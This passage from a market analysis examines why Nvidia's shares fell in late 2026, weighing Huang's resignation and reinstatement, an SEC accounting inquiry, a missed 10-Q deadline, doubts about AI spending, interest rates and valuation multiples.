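| 13 November | about $166 | 30% | Huang resigns |
| 20 November | about $128 | 46% | Nvidia's results, accounting inquiry |
| 23 November | about $170 | 28% | Huang returns |
| 1 December | $154.57 | 34% | |
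| 4 December | about $139 | 41% | late quarterly report |

The October record was barely higher than the $235.74 the shares had reached in May. About two-fifths of the fall from the record to the November low came before 8 November, when Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation of Huang. The main news about AI spending in those weeks was the hyperscalers' results, after which Alphabet and Amazon shares dropped sharply.

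Huang resigned on 12 November after revelations of extramarital affairs, one of them with a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The newspaper also reports that American authorities have investigated Megaspeed over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. American intelligence reportedly suspects the former executive of working for Beijing. China denies this, Megaspeed maintains that it operates lawfully, and Huang has said he does not believe she was a spy. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. The shares lost about 13% that week.

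On Monday 16 November Nvidia fell 4.1%, less than most other chip makers. AMD lost 5.6%, and Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each lost more than 6%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). On Tuesday software companies led the declines. Salesforce lost 9.5% and ServiceNow 6.5%, while Nvidia fell only 0.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

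Nvidia published its results that evening. The shares rose after hours and early on Wednesday, then closed 2.9% lower, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, gained 0.4%.

### The regulator's inquiry and Huang's return

Nvidia's shares fell 14% on Friday 20 November. Reuters reported that day that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, were examining potential accounting issues at the company (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). The Wall Street Journal had disclosed the inquiry on Tuesday, but the focus on accounting was new.

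The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, as many SEC investigations do. It is not evidence of wrongdoing. Press reports noted that in 2025 Nvidia began listing sales by the location of customers' headquarters instead of by billing address. Singapore then disappeared from its breakdown of revenue by country. Nobody has established that the SEC is examining this change.

The change affects where Nvidia lists a sale but not its total revenue. Investors have more reason to worry about whether some chips went to buyers that American rules forbid, because Nvidia could lose those sales if the government enforced the rules more strictly.

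Nvidia's chairman had ruled out Huang's return, but on Monday 23 November the board reinstated him. President Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" the directors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported after the close, in *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*, that the shares had risen 33%. They had lost 46% and needed to rise 85% to recover, so the jump regained only about two-fifths of the loss. It returned the price to roughly its level at the end of the week in which Huang resigned. Watkins (2026) reported in *Bull trap?* that selling resumed the next day.

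### The late quarterly report

On Friday 4 December Nvidia missed the deadline for filing its full quarterly report with the SEC, for the first time since 2006. Its shares fell 7.8%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). They had been down 9.1% at $136.81 during trading, which valued the company at $3.30 trillion (每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026)). Kress had said on Tuesday that she still expected to file on time.

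Nvidia told the SEC that it had found material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting, which are flaws serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go unnoticed. The company said that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as company policy required. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that the company also withdrew its past assurances about its controls, and that investors can no longer rely on its auditor's opinion of them. Nvidia plans to file its delayed quarterly report within the allowed five-day extension.

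The record revenue may still be correct, since a company with poor controls can have accurate accounts. But Nvidia is also rechecking whether certain shipments in Taiwan complied with export rules and whether they affect its accounts, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Until Nvidia files the report, investors have only the summary it published on 17 November, so they have some reason to pay less for the same reported profit.

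On the day of the filing, the Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and shares in CoreWeave and other data center companies also fell, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 1.5%, which left it about 7% below its record. Nvidia made up around 5.5% of the index, so its fall accounted for less than a third of the day's loss.

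### The spending doubt and the company's crisis

AP attributed the market's nearly two-month slide mainly to worry that AI will not produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. The falls at other chip makers fit this explanation. In the week of Nvidia's results, Nvidia lost 23%, Micron almost 24%, and AMD and Broadcom more than 10% each. The other three companies had no scandal or missing chief executive, so at least 10 percentage points of Nvidia's fall were probably common to chip makers.

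Micron's fall is ambiguous evidence because the company sells memory to Nvidia, whose supply commitments had reached $390 billion by October. Trouble at Nvidia could reduce Micron's orders even if other customers kept spending.

The S&P 500 lost roughly $8 trillion between 6 October and 20 November. Nvidia lost $2.6 trillion, about a third of that, and the other companies in the index lost about 8% of their value on average. Most of the other companies' losses came after 13 November, the day after Huang resigned. The index was then only about 3% below its record, and Nvidia's fall accounted for most of that. The index lost about 8% over the following week, and Nvidia accounted for roughly a sixth of that loss.

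AP's explanation therefore fits the chip makers better than it fits the timing of the market's fall. The hyperscalers had published their budgets and cash flows two weeks before the worst week, and they planned to spend more in 2027. Investors may have needed time to change their minds, or fear may have spread from Nvidia to the rest of the market.

The rally of 23 November is some evidence that fear had spread. Huang's return gave investors no new information about whether data centers would earn back their cost, yet the S&P 500 rose about 5%, and Nvidia's 33% gain accounts for only about a third of that. If investors had sold the other companies purely because they doubted AI spending, those shares should have risen much less on the news. Lenders to some of Nvidia's customers also had a practical reason to care whether Nvidia was in trouble, because Nvidia guarantees and invests in those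 customers.

The same rally gives a rough estimate of how much market value the company's own crisis had cost it. The Nasdaq Composite rose 6.5% that day, so about 26 percentage points of Nvidia's gain, worth around $800 billion, were specific to Nvidia. That figure overstates the value investors placed on Huang's management, because it includes relief at a decision that seemed to end the uncertainty. Nvidia's shares had also lost part of the gain by 1 December.

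By then Huang had been back for a week, but the shares were still 19% below their price on 6 November, before the board's investigation began. Some of that gap probably reflects the investigations, which his return did not end. Doubts about spending best explain the earlier 19% fall, before 6 November, which is harder to attribute to the crisis. In the two weeks after 6 November, the crisis probably mattered at least as much as those doubts, because Nvidia lost 13% in the week before its results and then, in the results week, about twice as much as AMD or Broadcom may have lost.

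### Oil and interest rates

Oil prices and interest rates were a separate reason for lower share prices in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Brent crude, the international benchmark, ranged from about $72 to $114 a barrel. Expensive oil raises inflation, and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to bring inflation down. By 1 December the American government was paying 5.05% to borrow for ten years.

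Investors who can earn 5% with little risk want a higher return from shares, and that lowers share prices. Higher rates also raise borrowing costs for data center builders, which adds to the doubts about their spending.

This probably held down share prices throughout the year, and it helps to explain the fall in March, when the whole market dropped. It is a poor explanation for the autumn. On three of the days with large moves, oil or rates moved in the wrong direction:

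- On 16 November American crude fell 3.2% as shipments through the Strait of Hormuz recovered. Utility shares, which usually suffer when investors expect higher rates, rose slightly. The S&P 500 lost 1.9%.
- On 1 December Brent rose 4.6% and the ten-year rate climbed from 4.93% to 5.05%. Nvidia gained 2.5%.
- On 4 December a weak jobs report led traders to expect fewer rate rises in 2027. Nvidia lost 7.8%.

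The changes in rates were also too small to explain the fall. At the October record, Nvidia's shares traded at about 27 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized. That implies a gap of 3.8 percentage points between the discount rate and long-term growth, by the formula used earlier for software companies. The discount rate would have to rise by more than three points to bring the price down from $236 to $128 if expected growth stayed the same. In November traders thought a quarter-point rate increase in December was almost certain, and one Fed governor argued for half a point.

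By then the Fed was studying both of the AI fears from February. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said on 16 November that staff were modelling three scenarios for AI: a productivity boom, rising unemployment, and a disappointing payoff that drags down share prices.

### Nvidia's multiple and the doubts of February

The multiples below use four times the latest quarter's adjusted profit instead of forecasts, which makes them cruder but easier to compare over the year. The February profit here is an estimate that deducts the cost of paying staff in shares, as Nvidia's later figures do.

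| | Share price | Latest quarterly profit × 4 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | $184.89 | $6.22 | 30 |
| 6 October | about $236 | $8.88 | 27 |
| 20 November | about $128 | $10.72 | 12 |
| 4 December | about $139 | $10.72 | 13 |

Between February and October, Nvidia's shares rose because profit grew 43% while the earnings multiple fell by only about a tenth. The multiple then halved over the next two months. Reported profit was still rising, so the autumn fall in the share price came entirely from investors paying less for each dollar of profit. The multiple had also fallen on 26 February, but only by 5% to 12%, depending on how far analysts raised their forecasts.

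With a discount rate of 10%, a price of $139 implies that Nvidia's profit will grow about 2% a year forever, compared with 6% to 7% at February's price. If investors expected no growth, the shares would be worth about $107. If they expected customers' cutbacks to halve profit permanently, the shares would be worth about $54. Even after the fall, the price therefore implied that investors expected demand for Nvidia's chips to last. If they required a return above 10% because of the investigations, the price would have implied growth of more than 2%.

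The hyperscalers kept raising their spending in 2026, so the autumn price fall does not confirm the doubts raised in February, though these companies can still cut their plans for 2027. OpenAI's slower sales in the autumn are better evidence for those doubts than Nvidia's share price, because they bear directly on whether the buyers of computing power can pay for it.

Investors who sold at the close on 26 February avoided a 25% loss by 4 December, though they missed a 27% gain by the middle of May. The shares have fallen to about $140, the target set by Jay Goldberg, the only analyst with a Sell rating in February. Goldberg was wrong that Nvidia could not beat forecasts by much, since the revenue it reported in November beat the consensus estimate by 6%. His argument about the methods Nvidia used to win orders looks stronger than it did in February, because the company now guarantees far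 more of its customers' payments.
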